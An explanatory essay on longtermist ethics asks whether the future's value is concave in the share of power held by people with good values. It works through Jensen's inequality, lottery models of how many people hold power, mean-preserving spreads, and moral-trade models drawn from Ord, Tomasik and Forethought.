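# Is the value of the future concave in the share of power held by people with good values?

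## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Researchers who study the long-term future disagree about how much its value depends on who holds power when people make decisions with lasting effects. Part of the disagreement is about how much value people with good values could bring about if they held only a small share of the world's power. They might achieve a proportional share of the future's potential value, much more than that, or almost none. The answer helps determine whether concentrated power is bad for the future even when bad people are no more likely than good people to gain it.

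Two prospects illustrate the question. In the first, people with good values hold 1% of world power for certain, and people who want other things hold the remaining 99%. In the second, people with good values have a 1% chance of controlling everything and a 99% chance of controlling nothing, as would happen if a single ruler were picked by lot from a population in which one person in a hundred has good values. Their expected share of power is 1% in both cases. Whether the expected value of the future is also the same depends on the shape of the curve that relates the future's value to their share of power. Drawing that curve requires some definitions.

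### Power, good values and the value curve

Power here means a say in how people use the resources of the long-term future, and a powerholder is anyone with such a say. These resources are vast. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, puts the number of galaxies within humanity's reach at 20 billion. A group's share of power is the fraction of the future's resources that it would direct if it made no deals with anyone. Anything the group gains through deals counts towards the value of the future but doesn't change its share. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the same two authors, also weights people by their power in considering what fraction of them might come to hold the correct moral view. The bargaining Forethought describes would mostly happen before large-scale space settlement, so the parties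 would exchange claims to resources that nobody has reached yet.

Good values are harder to define, because philosophers disagree about whether values can be correct. Moral realists think that some moral view is correct whatever anyone believes, so for them the people with good values are those who hold that view. Anti-realists deny that there is such a view, so for them the phrase has to refer to somebody's judgement. From here on, good values for anti-realists will mean the values that the person judging the future would endorse on reflection. This standard is more promising than that person's present preferences, which include wishes about themselves, such as the wish not to starve, and a whole society can hardly converge on everyone's wishes of that kind. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, a later piece on how many people should share power, also uses the reflective standard.

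On the anti-realist reading, then, the curve depends on who is judging, and two judges looking at the same world may disagree about what share of power people with good values hold. They could disagree even if they shared a moral theory. Forethought points out that two people might both, after reflection, accept classical utilitarianism, which ranks futures by their total happiness, and still differ over which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

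On either reading, "people with good values" covers only those who hold the right view and would put most of their resources behind it. The second condition is needed because people can hold a view without acting on it. For example, many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

Here, *s* is the share of power held by people with good values, and the value curve, V(*s*), gives the value of the resulting future as a fraction of the best achievable. Forethought defines this scale using gambles. Extinction has value 0, and a best feasible future, meaning one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, has value 1. A future has value 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. Some moral views don't fit this scale because they hold that certain futures cannot be compared. For views that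 do fit, expected value is the right quantity for choosing between a certainty and a gamble.

To simplify, let V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 1, though neither is quite true. V(0) could be above zero, because people who care nothing for the good may still produce some of it, since knowledge and health serve almost any aim. It could also be below zero, because they may create suffering. V(1) could be below 1, because people with good values who held all the power might still be stuck with an earlier decision. The method is the same whatever the two values are, because we always compare the value of the gamble, 0.99 × V(0) + 0.01 × V(1), with V(0.01).

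Writing V as a function of *s* alone is a bigger simplification, because the value of the future also depends on what everyone else wants. At *s* = 0.01, the other 99% of power might belong to people who are easily satisfied, or to people who want every galaxy for something else. V(0.01) is an average over such cases, so much of the disagreement about the curve comes from different assumptions about these other people.

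### Concave, linear and convex curves

A curve is concave if each extra unit of share adds less value than the one before, linear if each adds the same, and convex if each adds more. Three simple formulas illustrate how much these shapes can differ, but nobody has measured the real curve.

| Shape | Formula | V(0.01) | V(0.10) | V(0.50) | V(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | V = √*s* | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1 |
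| Linear | V = *s* | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Convex | V = *s*² | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 |

On the concave curve, the first percentage point of power adds 0.10 to the value of the future, the second adds about 0.04, and the hundredth adds about 0.005. Having 10% of world power is worth 3.2 times as much as having 1% on this curve, ten times as much on the linear curve, and a hundred times as much on the convex curve, where the early points add almost nothing and the last adds about 0.02.

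Jensen's inequality, which bears the name of the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, connects these shapes with the choice between the two prospects. For any concave V and any uncertain share S,

E[V(S)] ≤ V(E[S]).

If the curve is concave, the expected value of the future with an uncertain share is at most its value with the average share held for certain. If the curve is strictly concave, with no straight stretches, and the share is uncertain, the expected value is strictly lower.

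A concave curve lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has a height of 0.01 at *s* = 0.01. The gamble is also worth 0.01 on all three curves, because it only ever lands on those endpoints: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The sure share is worth V(0.01), the height of the curve itself, which is more than 0.01 on any strictly concave curve. On the square-root curve it is 0.10, ten times the value of the gamble. On the linear curve the two are worth the same, and on the convex curve the sure share is worth a hundredth of the gamble.

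The loss in expected value is smaller when the share varies less. On the square-root curve, even odds of a 0.5% or 1.5% share give an expected value of 0.097, about 3% below the 0.10 that a certain 1% would give. With even odds of nothing or 2%, the loss is 29%. For a small spread around an average share μ, the loss is roughly ½ × |V″(μ)| × Var(S), where V″ measures how sharply the curve bends and Var(S) is the variance of the share. There is therefore little or no loss if the curve is straight or the share hardly varies.

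Real curves may also change shape along the way. Forethought gives a made-up example of a world where hardly anyone's values converge. You hold a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all of it. That is ten times what would be proportional to your power, and Forethought attributes the surplus to moral trade (exchanges that each party thinks good by its own moral view) and to the chance of influencing the biggest decisions. If your power grows a hundredfold, the value does too, to a millionth. This first stretch of the curve is therefore straight, with a slope of ten, but the curve has to flatten somewhere, because at that slope a tenth of all power would already achieve all of that value. On the straight stretch, you lose no expected value by taking a fair gamble between one tiny share of power and another.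 But a one-in-a-billion chance of total control is worth only a tenth as much as a billionth of all power held for certain.

### Two ways for the curve to bend

A concave value curve can arise from the moral view or from trade. To separate these sources, let *r*(*s*) be the fraction of all resources that ends up serving good values when people with good values start with a share *s*, and let *f* be the moral value of having that fraction serve them. Then V(*s*) = *f*(*r*(*s*)). Without trade, *r*(*s*) = *s*.

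Diminishing returns in the moral view make *f* concave. Many people find it natural to think that a civilisation of a hundred billion flourishing people, free and at peace, already has much of the value that any future could have, so filling more galaxies would add little. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) reports its authors' common-sense intuition that no future would be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed utopia of this sort for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. Intuitions like these suggest an upper bound on value. The paper mentions the hyperbolic tangent, which climbs and then levels off, as one function for modelling such a bound. If V(*s*) = tanh(*ks*)/tanh(*k*), a larger *k* means that value gets close to its bound sooner. With *k* = 100, a 1% share achieves 0.76 of all possible value without any trade. With *k* = 0.1, it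 achieves 0.01003, and the curve is for practical purposes a straight line.

Which *k* is right depends on what the bound applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, including any civilisations elsewhere, then everything humanity does is a tiny step along a very long curve, and a smooth concave curve is almost straight over a tiny step. Forethought concludes that people who bound the value of the whole universe can in practice treat value as linear in resources, and that much the same holds for a bound on humanity's own contribution if that bound is extremely high. Value is noticeably concave only if the bound is low and applies to the difference humanity makes, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think views of that kind have serious problems. Using this source of concavity to choose between the two prospects is also somewhat circular. The scale of value comes from preferences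 between gambles, so a person whose scale flattens early already prefers modest certainties to long shots.

Trade instead changes *r*. Someone who thinks that twice the resources are always worth twice as much, so that *f* is a straight line, can still face a concave value curve if a small share of power gets her a larger share of what she values. This might happen if most other powerholders cared only about the nearby galaxies and would give up the distant ones for little in return. Her moral view does not guarantee this outcome, which depends on what other people want and whether they keep their agreements. These are factual questions, and the evidence could go either way. Without trade, the value curve is a straight line again. If groups divide up space and each uses its own part, then on a linear view, as Forethought describes it, the future could have anywhere from about 0 to 100% of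 its possible value, depending on how much of the cosmos the right people control.

The two sources can also compound. If a 1% share of power secures 10% of the resources through trade, and the moral view has square-root returns, the future achieves about 32% of its potential. *The value of moral diversity* assumes that the correct view is linear, which excludes the first source, but it suggests that diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for spreading power widely.

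### The exchange of August 2025

The question about the shape of the curve came up in a few comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Forethought had released *Convergence and Compromise* on 3 August 2025, and five days later MacAskill posted a summary under both authors' names. The essay lists concentrated power as one thing that could block a very good future. It briefly argues that when only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral views, and so less likely that trade can give those views much influence.

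On 11 August, a commenter called OscarD replied in the thread below *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). OscarD accepted the conclusion but doubted the reason given for it. A small group chosen by chance is more likely to contain nobody with the correct view, but it is also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of people who hold it. A smaller group therefore increases the variance of that proportion without changing its average. OscarD argued that this variance is harmful because value is concave in the share of power in good hands, so 10% of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as 1%. OscarD attributed the concavity to "trade and compromise". MacAskill answered the next day, "Yes, this was meant to be the argument".

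The correction matters because the sentence in the essay mentions only the chance that good values go missing. If the curve were straight, the chance of their being over-represented would exactly offset that loss, so this argument against concentrated power depends on the curve being concave. OscarD noted in passing that people who seek power may have worse values on average, but that is a separate objection that would hold even if the curve were straight.

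Moorhouse also replied on 12 August. He said that OscarD's reason sounded right "for certain concave views", which shifts the argument slightly from what trade can achieve to diminishing returns in the moral view itself. He warned that on such views bad outcomes could weigh more heavily than good ones. He also suggested that when there are very few powerholders, each has fewer partners to trade with and may gain less from trade, even if its values are linear. He added that he had not thought this through and could be wrong. If he is right, the number of powerholders changes the height of the curve as well as the spread of shares along it, and Jensen's inequality, which compares points on one fixed curve, understates the loss from concentration.

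## How a smaller group of powerholders widens the range of outcomes

OscarD's argument fits a simple model. Suppose a fraction *p* of a very large population has good values. A lottery picks *N* people from this population and gives them equal say over the long-term future, while everyone else gets none. The picks are independent, so you can't infer one winner's values from another's. A small *N* represents a bottleneck, meaning a narrowing of the group that holds power when people make lasting decisions.

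Let *K* be the number of winners with good values, so that people with good values hold a share S = *K*/*N*. Each winner adds 1/*N* to this share with probability *p* and otherwise adds nothing. That comes to *p*/*N* on average, and *N* winners together add *p*. The expected share is therefore *p* whether one person holds power or a billion people do. The variance does depend on *N*. One winner's contribution has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*², and the variances of independent contributions add up, so

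Var(S) = *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*.

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is inversely proportional to the square root of *N*. If one person in a hundred has good values, the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points for a single ruler, 1 point for a group of a hundred and 0.1 points for a group of ten thousand.

### Missing good values and over-represented ones

If each of *N* powerholders independently has a probability *p* of having good values, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* = 1%, this is 99% for one powerholder, 90% for ten and 37% for a hundred. Forethought's original sentence about concentrated power is based only on this probability. But each person with good values holds more power in a smaller group. With two powerholders, there is a 98.01% chance that neither has good values, a 1.98% chance that one does and holds half the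 power, and a 0.01% chance that both do. The expected share of power held by people with good values is 0.99% + 0.01% = 1%, the same as for a single ruler.

For any *N*, the average share in the cases where at least one powerholder has good values is *p*/(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*). Multiplying this by the chance of such a case, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, gives *p*. A smaller *N* therefore makes such cases less likely but raises the average share in them by exactly enough to keep the overall average at *p*.

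In reply to MacAskill and Moorhouse, OscarD described the second effect as a higher probability of an unusually high fraction of good people, but a smaller group doesn't always raise that probability. If 1% of people have good values, the chance that they get at least double their expected share of power is 26% in a group of a hundred and only 1% with a single ruler. A single ruler with good values, however, has a hundred times that expected share. The two effects balance only when each chance is multiplied by the size of its surplus or shortfall.

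The table adds the value of the future for two of the illustrative curves, again with *p* = 1%.

| Powerholders | Chance that none has good values | Average good share if at least one does | Expected value, V = *s* | Expected value, V = √*s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 90% | 10.5% | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.6% | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1.0% | 0.010 | 0.099 |
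| Very many | 0% | 1.0% | 0.010 | 0.100 |

The 0.031 for a group of ten comes mostly from the case where exactly one member has good values, which has a 9.14% chance. That person holds a tenth of all power, which is worth √0.1 = 0.316, so this case contributes 0.0289. There is a 0.42% chance that exactly two members have good values. Together they hold a fifth of all power, which is worth √0.2 = 0.447, so this case contributes another 0.0019. Cases with three or more such members contribute less than 0.0001 in total.

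When the group shrinks from ten people to one, the chance that anyone with good values holds power falls from 9.6% to 1%, while their average share in the favourable cases rises from about 10% to 100%. These changes offset each other, so the linear column stays constant. On the square-root curve, however, the future in a favourable case becomes only about three times as good, rising from 0.32 to 1, while favourable cases become almost ten times rarer, so most of the expected value is lost.

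The table also suggests that the gains from a wider group mostly run out at around a thousand people. On the square-root curve, a single ruler achieves 90% less than a very large group would, a group of ten 69% less, a group of a hundred 23% less, and a group of a thousand about 1% less. So at this *p*, the model gives a strong reason to prefer a thousand powerholders to ten, but almost no reason to prefer a billion to a million.

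The quantity in the last two columns, E[V(S)], is the expected value of a function of the average of *N* independent yes-or-no draws. *Probability and Korovkin's Theorem* (Fochler, 2014) explains that this is the function's *N*th Bernstein polynomial, which mathematicians use to approximate curves. If V is continuous, E[V(S)] approaches V(*p*) as *N* grows, so a very large group has an expected value close to V at the population's own share of good values.

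Forethought's sentence needs no correction for one kind of curve, where any share of power above zero secures the same value *v*. Expected value is then *v* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*), so only the chance of including somebody with good values matters. On a linear curve, that chance makes no difference by itself, and the square-root curve lies in between. Whether it matters that good values might be absent therefore depends on how much a lone good powerholder can achieve with a share of 1/*N*.

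### The approximation and where it fails

For large groups there is a convenient formula. Approximating the curve near *p* by a parabola and taking expectations gives

E[V(S)] ≈ V(*p*) + ½ V″(*p*) × *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*.

This is the earlier rule for small spreads with the model's variance put in, so the loss halves whenever the group doubles in size.

On the square-root curve with *p* = 1%, V″(*p*) is −250 and the formula becomes 0.100 − 1.24/*N*. For a thousand powerholders it gives 0.099, which is right. For a hundred it gives 0.088, but the true figure is 0.077. For ten it gives −0.024 and for a single ruler −1.14. Both are impossible because no outcome in the model is worth less than zero.

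The formula is inaccurate because it replaces the square-root curve with a parabola that matches it at 1%. In a group of ten, the share can only be 0, 10%, 20% and so on, so it is never close to 1%. The parabola puts the value of a 10% share at −0.46 instead of 0.32, and the value of having nobody good at 0.04 instead of 0. The first error has more effect when *N* is ten, which makes the formula too pessimistic, and the second has more effect when *N* is a hundred, which makes it too optimistic.

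The mathematical result behind the formula doesn't guarantee accuracy for small groups. It goes back to E. V. Voronovskaya and describes what happens as *N* goes to infinity while *p* stays fixed. *A Note on Approximation by Bernstein Polynomials* (Bajšanski and Bojanić, 1964) gives the conditions that the function must be bounded and must have a second derivative at the point in question. How large *N* has to be depends on *Np*, the expected number of powerholders with good values. When *p* is small, the standard deviation of the share divided by its average is roughly 1/√(*Np*). So when *Np* = 1, the typical deviation is about as large as the average share, and a formula for small spreads no longer applies.

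This matters because good values may be very rare. Forethought roughly estimates that between one in a million and one in four people would end up devoted to the correct values. At one in a million, even a thousand powerholders are a tiny group by this standard, since *Np* is only 0.001. On the square-root curve, the approximation gives an expected value of −0.124, but the true value is about 0.00003. For a very large group, it would be 0.001.

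When *Np* is well below 1, a different approximation works much better. The group will almost always contain nobody with good values, occasionally one such person and hardly ever two, so

E[V(S)] ≈ *Np* × V(1/*N*).

The first factor is close to the chance of having one good powerholder, and the second is what that person can achieve with a 1/*N* share. Forethought calls each additional powerholder another "shot on goal", though its own model also includes rivals who compete for the same resources. In the model here, each additional powerholder also makes everyone's share smaller. On a linear curve, what a good powerholder can achieve falls in proportion to their share, so adding powerholders doesn't change the expected value. On the square-root curve, expected value is about *p*√*N*, so having ten times as many powerholders multiplies it by about 3.2.

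When good values are rarer, it also takes a larger group to capture most of the possible gains. On the square-root curve, the fraction of V(*p*) that a group achieves depends almost entirely on *Np* when *p* is small. It is about 31% at *Np* = 0.1, 77% at *Np* = 1 and 99% at *Np* = 10. Reaching 99% therefore takes a thousand powerholders if one person in a hundred has good values, and ten million if one in a million does. An oligarchy of a few thousand randomly chosen people is thus little cause for concern if good values are common, but nearly as bad as a dictatorship if they are rare.

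### Mean-preserving spreads

The conclusion that smaller groups do worse on a concave curve doesn't rest on either approximation. It follows from a piece of economics about what it means for one gamble to be riskier than another. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, compared four possible answers. Gamble Y might be riskier than gamble X because:

- Y has the same distribution as X plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever value X takes;
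- everyone with a concave utility function prefers X, or at least doesn't prefer Y;
- someone could turn X into Y by moving probability from the middle towards both ends without changing the mean, a change they call a mean-preserving spread;
- Y has a larger variance.

They proved that the noise, the concave preferences and repeated spreading all give the same ranking of gambles. Variance gives a different one.

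In a simple model, one lottery picks a hundred people, and a second picks ten of them to hold all the power. If 3% of the hundred have good values, then on average 3% of the ten do, and the same holds for any other percentage. The share in the smaller group is therefore the share in the larger group plus noise that averages zero. By Rothschild and Stiglitz's theorem, the expected value is no higher with the smaller group for any concave curve, including curves with kinks, where the parabola formula doesn't apply because there is no second derivative. *The Value of Context* (2024), which compares human evaluators with algorithms, proves the same relation between the averages of small and large samples in general.

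The case against bottlenecks applies even to people who are not risk averters, whom Rothschild and Stiglitz define as people with concave utility functions. If each extra centimetre of rain adds less to the crop than the last, a farmer who wants only the largest average harvest should still prefer the same moderate rainfall every year to alternating drought and flood, because steady rain produces more on average. Similarly, if value is concave in the share of power, an uncertain share produces less value on average than a certain share of the same average size. Someone who maximises expected value would object to the uncertainty for that reason, even though she would take a 51% chance of a best feasible future and a 49% chance of a worthless one over a certainty of half the value. A person who also disliked uncertainty about value itself would have a separate reason to prefer large groups,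 which would apply even if the curve were linear.

The theorem's converse limits what the bottleneck argument can show. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that only concave functions have an expected value that never rises when a gamble becomes riskier in their sense. If the value curve bends upwards in one region and downwards in another, some spreads raise expected value and others lower it. Majority rule could produce such a curve, since a share just below half might be worth far less than a share just above it. The effect of a bottleneck would then depend on how *p* compares with the majority threshold.

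OscarD's summary is not careful enough about variance. When a lottery picks powerholders with equal power, a smaller group has both a larger variance and a riskier share in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense, so either can stand in for the other. When power is unequal, a larger variance no longer guarantees a riskier share. If the powerholders have weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, adding up to 1, the expected share is still *p*, and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) times the sum of the squared weights.

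Suppose, for instance, that one person holds half of all power and 99 others divide the rest equally. The squared weights add up to just over a quarter, so the variance is slightly higher than with four equal powerholders, and this arrangement would rank slightly worse on variance alone. On the square-root curve with *p* = 1%, however, its expected value is 0.061, three times the 0.020 for four equals. The 99 minor powerholders make it much more likely that somebody with good values has at least a little power, and on this curve a small share of power adds a lot of value. Neither arrangement is a mean-preserving spread of the other, so different concave curves can rank them differently.

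Some unequal distributions of power can be definitively ranked by risk. Gonçalves, Madrid and Ramos (2026), in *Convex order, log-convexity and moments of averages of random variables*, call it a "familiar fact" that averages become less spread out as samples grow, and place it within majorization, the theory of when one list of numbers is more unequal than another. Under that theory, moving power from a weaker powerholder to a stronger one always makes the good share riskier. Giving half of all power to one of a hundred equal powerholders therefore cannot raise expected value on any concave curve. On the square-root curve, expected value falls from 0.077 to 0.061.

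### The assumptions behind the model

The model assumes that powerholders are drawn at random, but in real bottlenecks they are not. If power-seekers have worse values than average, as OscarD suggested, that harm adds to the loss shown in the table. If the people who gain power have unusually good values, a bottleneck could raise the expected share by enough to outweigh the loss from variance. On the square-root curve with *p* = 1%, a single ruler would need a 10% chance of having good values to match a very large random group in expected value.

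The result about sample averages does not require independent draws. *Expected loss of quasi-arithmetic means of exchangeable random variables* (2026) traces it to Marshall and Proschan, who noted that it also holds for exchangeable draws, which may be related as long as their order does not affect the probabilities. Uncertainty about *p* makes the draws related, because finding that one powerholder has good values is evidence that good values are common. Suppose there are even odds that 2% of people have good values or that nobody does. The expected share is still 1%, and larger groups still do better on a concave curve, but a very large group on the square-root curve now has an expected value of only 0.071 instead of 0.100. Spreading power more widely protects against an unlucky draw from humanity, but not against the possibility that few people have good values.

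Powerholders may also resemble one another because they chose one another. A standard model for this is Pólya's urn, in which you draw a ball and put it back with extra balls of the same colour, making that colour more likely on the next draw. *Convex ordering of Pólya random variables and monotonicity of the error estimate* (2022) shows that adding more balls after each draw increases the variance of the outcome but leaves its average unchanged. Outcomes under a thousand like-minded people may therefore vary about as much as under a far smaller group chosen at random.

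The model also assumes that people without good values are harmless, since a world with no good powerholders is worth zero and never less. Without that assumption, each new powerholder raises the chance of including someone who would destroy what the others value, and this risk could eventually outweigh the benefit of a larger group.

Finally, the model uses the same curve for every group size. V(*s*) averages over what the other powerholders might want, but that average could change with *N*. A single person holding 90% of power might be easier to bargain with than a million people, or might refuse to bargain at all.

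## The case that a small share is worth more than its proportion

How much people with good values can achieve with a small share of power depends on what everyone else would accept in exchange for the rest. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) named this kind of exchange and defined it as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants fewer animals to suffer, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks that animals don't matter morally. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to Paul's cause if he stops eating meat. Paul accepts because the deal sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Each gives up something that matters little by their own values and a lot by the other's,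 and neither has to change the other's mind.

Even opponents can trade if they agree about something else. Ord imagines one person about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and another about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Both would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam than have their donations cancel out.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is trust. Victoria needs to trust that Paul is keeping to his diet, which Ord calls factual trust. She could check on him from time to time, or both could put money in escrow and forfeit it if they broke the deal. She also needs to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. Contract law can't provide this, because no court can establish what Paul would otherwise have done. People might also start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay them to stop. And a trade that pleases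 both parties may make the world worse by a third person's standards. Ord doubts that these last two problems would make moral trade harmful overall, but he also doubts that its gains could match those of ordinary trade.

### From a bowed frontier to a value curve

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) applies the idea to a struggle over the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end most of the suffering in them, even if little wilderness survives. They are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on everything within reach. Each side has a 50% chance of winning, so if it values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, its expected value from the race is 50.

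The welfarists could instead propose to remove 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They could keep some examples of everything and add robot animals or simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as victory. Both sides would then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

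The extra ten points come from the shape of the frontier. If every possible outcome is plotted by its value to each side, the frontier is the outer edge of the plot, where neither side can gain without the other losing. The expected value of the race, like that of any gamble between the two total victories, lies on the straight line between them. The compromise lies beyond that line because the frontier bows outwards: the ecologists lose very little from the first animals the welfarists remove and more from later ones. For illustration, Tomasik uses the formula D = 100 − A²/100, where A is the value to the animal welfarists and D the value to the deep ecologists. On this frontier, the ecologists lose one point when the welfarists gain their first ten points and nineteen when the welfarists gain their last ten.

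Tomasik also calculates a bargain between unequal sides, in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight and the welfarists 20%. He uses John Nash's bargaining rule, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they could expect from fighting. The welfarists end up with about 34 instead of 20, and the ecologists with about 88 instead of 80. Repeating the calculation for other balances of power gives a curve for each side, showing how the value it gets changes with its share of power.

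| Share of power | Value to animal welfarists with that share | Value to deep ecologists with that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 21.9 | 14.5 |
| 20% | 33.3 | 28.1 |
| 50% | 60.8 | 63.1 |

Both sides always get more than their proportional share, but their curves have very different shapes. For the welfarists, 10% of power is worth only 3.6 times as much as 1%. For the ecologists it is worth 9.7 times as much, so the lower part of their curve is almost straight. The curves differ because ecologists with nearly all the power can grant the welfarists' most urgent requests while giving up almost nothing, whereas each point that welfarists in the same position give up gains the ecologists only about two. Trade therefore makes a very small share worth many times its proportion only if the majority loses almost nothing by granting what the minority most wants.

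### Why distant galaxies could be cheap

Forethought gives an everyday example of a minority in this position. A multi-millionaire wants to own every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Some museums and sentimental owners won't sell, but he can buy most of the coins with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because the other collectors would rather have his money.

For the cosmic version, suppose most people's moral views are close to common sense, and a flourishing civilisation in the Milky Way would give them nearly everything they want. A minority of total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies within reach, both get nearly the best future they could hope for. With 1% of power and no trade, the utilitarians would have claims to about 200 million of the 20 billion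 other galaxies and a hundredth of the Milky Way. By giving up that hundredth, they could get the remaining 19.8 billion galaxies, which the majority has little use for. On a plot like Tomasik's, the frontier would be almost a right angle, and both sides would get nearly 100 at the corner.

Location is only one thing people may value differently. Forethought suggests that some groups would want rocky planets to live on, while others would want to protect especially beautiful regions. Tomasik makes a similar point with two factions, one that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and one that wants to run simulations of happy lives. The first needs planets rich in iron and carbon and the second needs stars for energy, so they can trade planets for stars even if neither ever tires of getting more.

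People may also differ over timing and risk. Someone who wants to help people alive today may give up a large claim on the far future for a small amount now, and someone who doesn't mind waiting would gladly accept. It may be impossible to tell in advance whether aliens have settled a distant galaxy, so a group that dislikes risk could sell its uncertain claims to a group that doesn't mind. Tomasik compares this to insurance, which works even though only the customer is averse to the risk. An egoist who wants a single immortal copy of herself would have little hope of winning a fight for the universe, but almost any compromise could satisfy her. Investors often trade because they expect different things to happen, but Forethought thinks superintelligent advice might bring their expectations together, so this reason for trade may disappear.

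Two groups that want the same resources can sometimes use them jointly. Forethought calls such a use a hybrid good and gives the example of a group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom, which might agree to create a society of people who are both very blissful and very wise. Suppose that each group considers this society 90% as good as its own ideal use of the same resources, that each considers the other's ideal worthless, and that both value resources linearly. Without a deal, a majority with 99% of the resources would get 99% of what it could achieve with everything. It would do equally well if the minority handed over its 1% and the majority turned a tenth of the total into the hybrid, since 90% + 10% × 0.9 = 99%. The minority would then get 9% of what it could achieve with everything, nine times as much as it could get by itself. It could not get more,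 because a larger hybrid would leave the majority worse off than having no deal.

The ability to make a hybrid also gives a faction bargaining power. Tomasik imagines a faction that wants staples and finds a staple design that holds a paperclip inside. If it would otherwise leave the paperclips out, it can demand more than its share of resources for including them. People with good values could be on either side of such a deal, so a hybrid good doesn't always favour them.

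### An auction of the distant universe

We can use a simple model, which Forethought credits to MacAskill, to see how a whole value curve might look when many people trade. It divides powerholders into three types. Bodhisattvas have the correct values and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse flourishing beings. Rivals want just as much space for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or a cosmos that nobody touches. Easygoers are much more common than either, and might want a good human civilisation in the Milky Way without caring much about what happens beyond it.

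After an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly become far more capable, there is an auction of space resources. The easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, while more distant ones stay cheap. Bodhisattvas and rivals have equal budgets on average, so they divide the distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers. Those galaxies make up nearly all of the available resources, so with B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves

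B/(B + R)

of its potential value. In terms of power, if people with good values have a share *s* and rivals have a share *r*, then V(*s*) = *s*/(*s* + *r*).

If the bodhisattvas and their rivals each have 1% of spending, the easygoers spend the other 98% on the nearby galaxies. The remaining 2% buys nearly everything else, and the bodhisattvas get half of it. Raising the bodhisattvas' share tenfold, from 1% to 10%, at the easygoers' expense less than doubles the value of the future, from 50% to 91%. The table shows how this result depends on the rivals.

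| Share with good values | Value if rivals hold 0.1% | Value if rivals hold 1% | Value if rivals hold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Each column is concave. The curve is steep but nearly straight while bodhisattvas are much rarer than rivals, as in the rise from 1% to 9% in the last column, and it flattens once bodhisattvas outnumber rivals. All the concavity comes from the easygoers. Without them, rivals would hold everything the bodhisattvas didn't, so *r* would equal 1 − *s* and V(*s*) would equal *s*.

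It also matters whose power the bodhisattvas gain. If they and the rivals each have 1%, taking another percentage point from easygoers raises the value of the future from 50% to 67%. Taking it from the rivals instead raises the value to 100%, because no rivals are left. As long as the combined share of bodhisattvas and rivals stays fixed, value is proportional to the bodhisattvas' share.

### How many powerholders the model calls for

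Forethought plots how expected value rises with the number of powerholders and then levels off. An exact formula for this curve can be derived from the earlier lottery. Suppose each of the *N* winners is chosen independently and is a bodhisattva with probability *p*, a rival with probability *q* and otherwise an easygoer. The chance that all *N* are easygoers is (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*. In that case nobody develops the distant galaxies, and the model values the future at approximately zero.

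In every other case, at least one person wants the distant galaxies. Each person who does is a bodhisattva with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*), however many of them there are, so that is also the expected fraction of bodhisattvas among them. Multiplying it by the chance that such a person exists gives

E[V] = *p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*].

Forethought's illustration has one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people, for which the formula gives these values.

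| Powerholders | Expected number of bodhisattvas | Chance that anyone wants the distant galaxies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02% | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 18% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 86% | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 10 | nearly 100% | 0.50 |

Expected value is almost proportional to the number of powerholders at first, because each new person is another chance to include a bodhisattva. It reaches 99% of its maximum at about 23,000 people. After that, adding powerholders makes the bodhisattvas' fraction more predictable but doesn't raise its average. Expected value is 0.50 with either 100,000 or a million powerholders, but the fraction typically differs from a half by about 11 percentage points in the first case and about 3.5 in the second.

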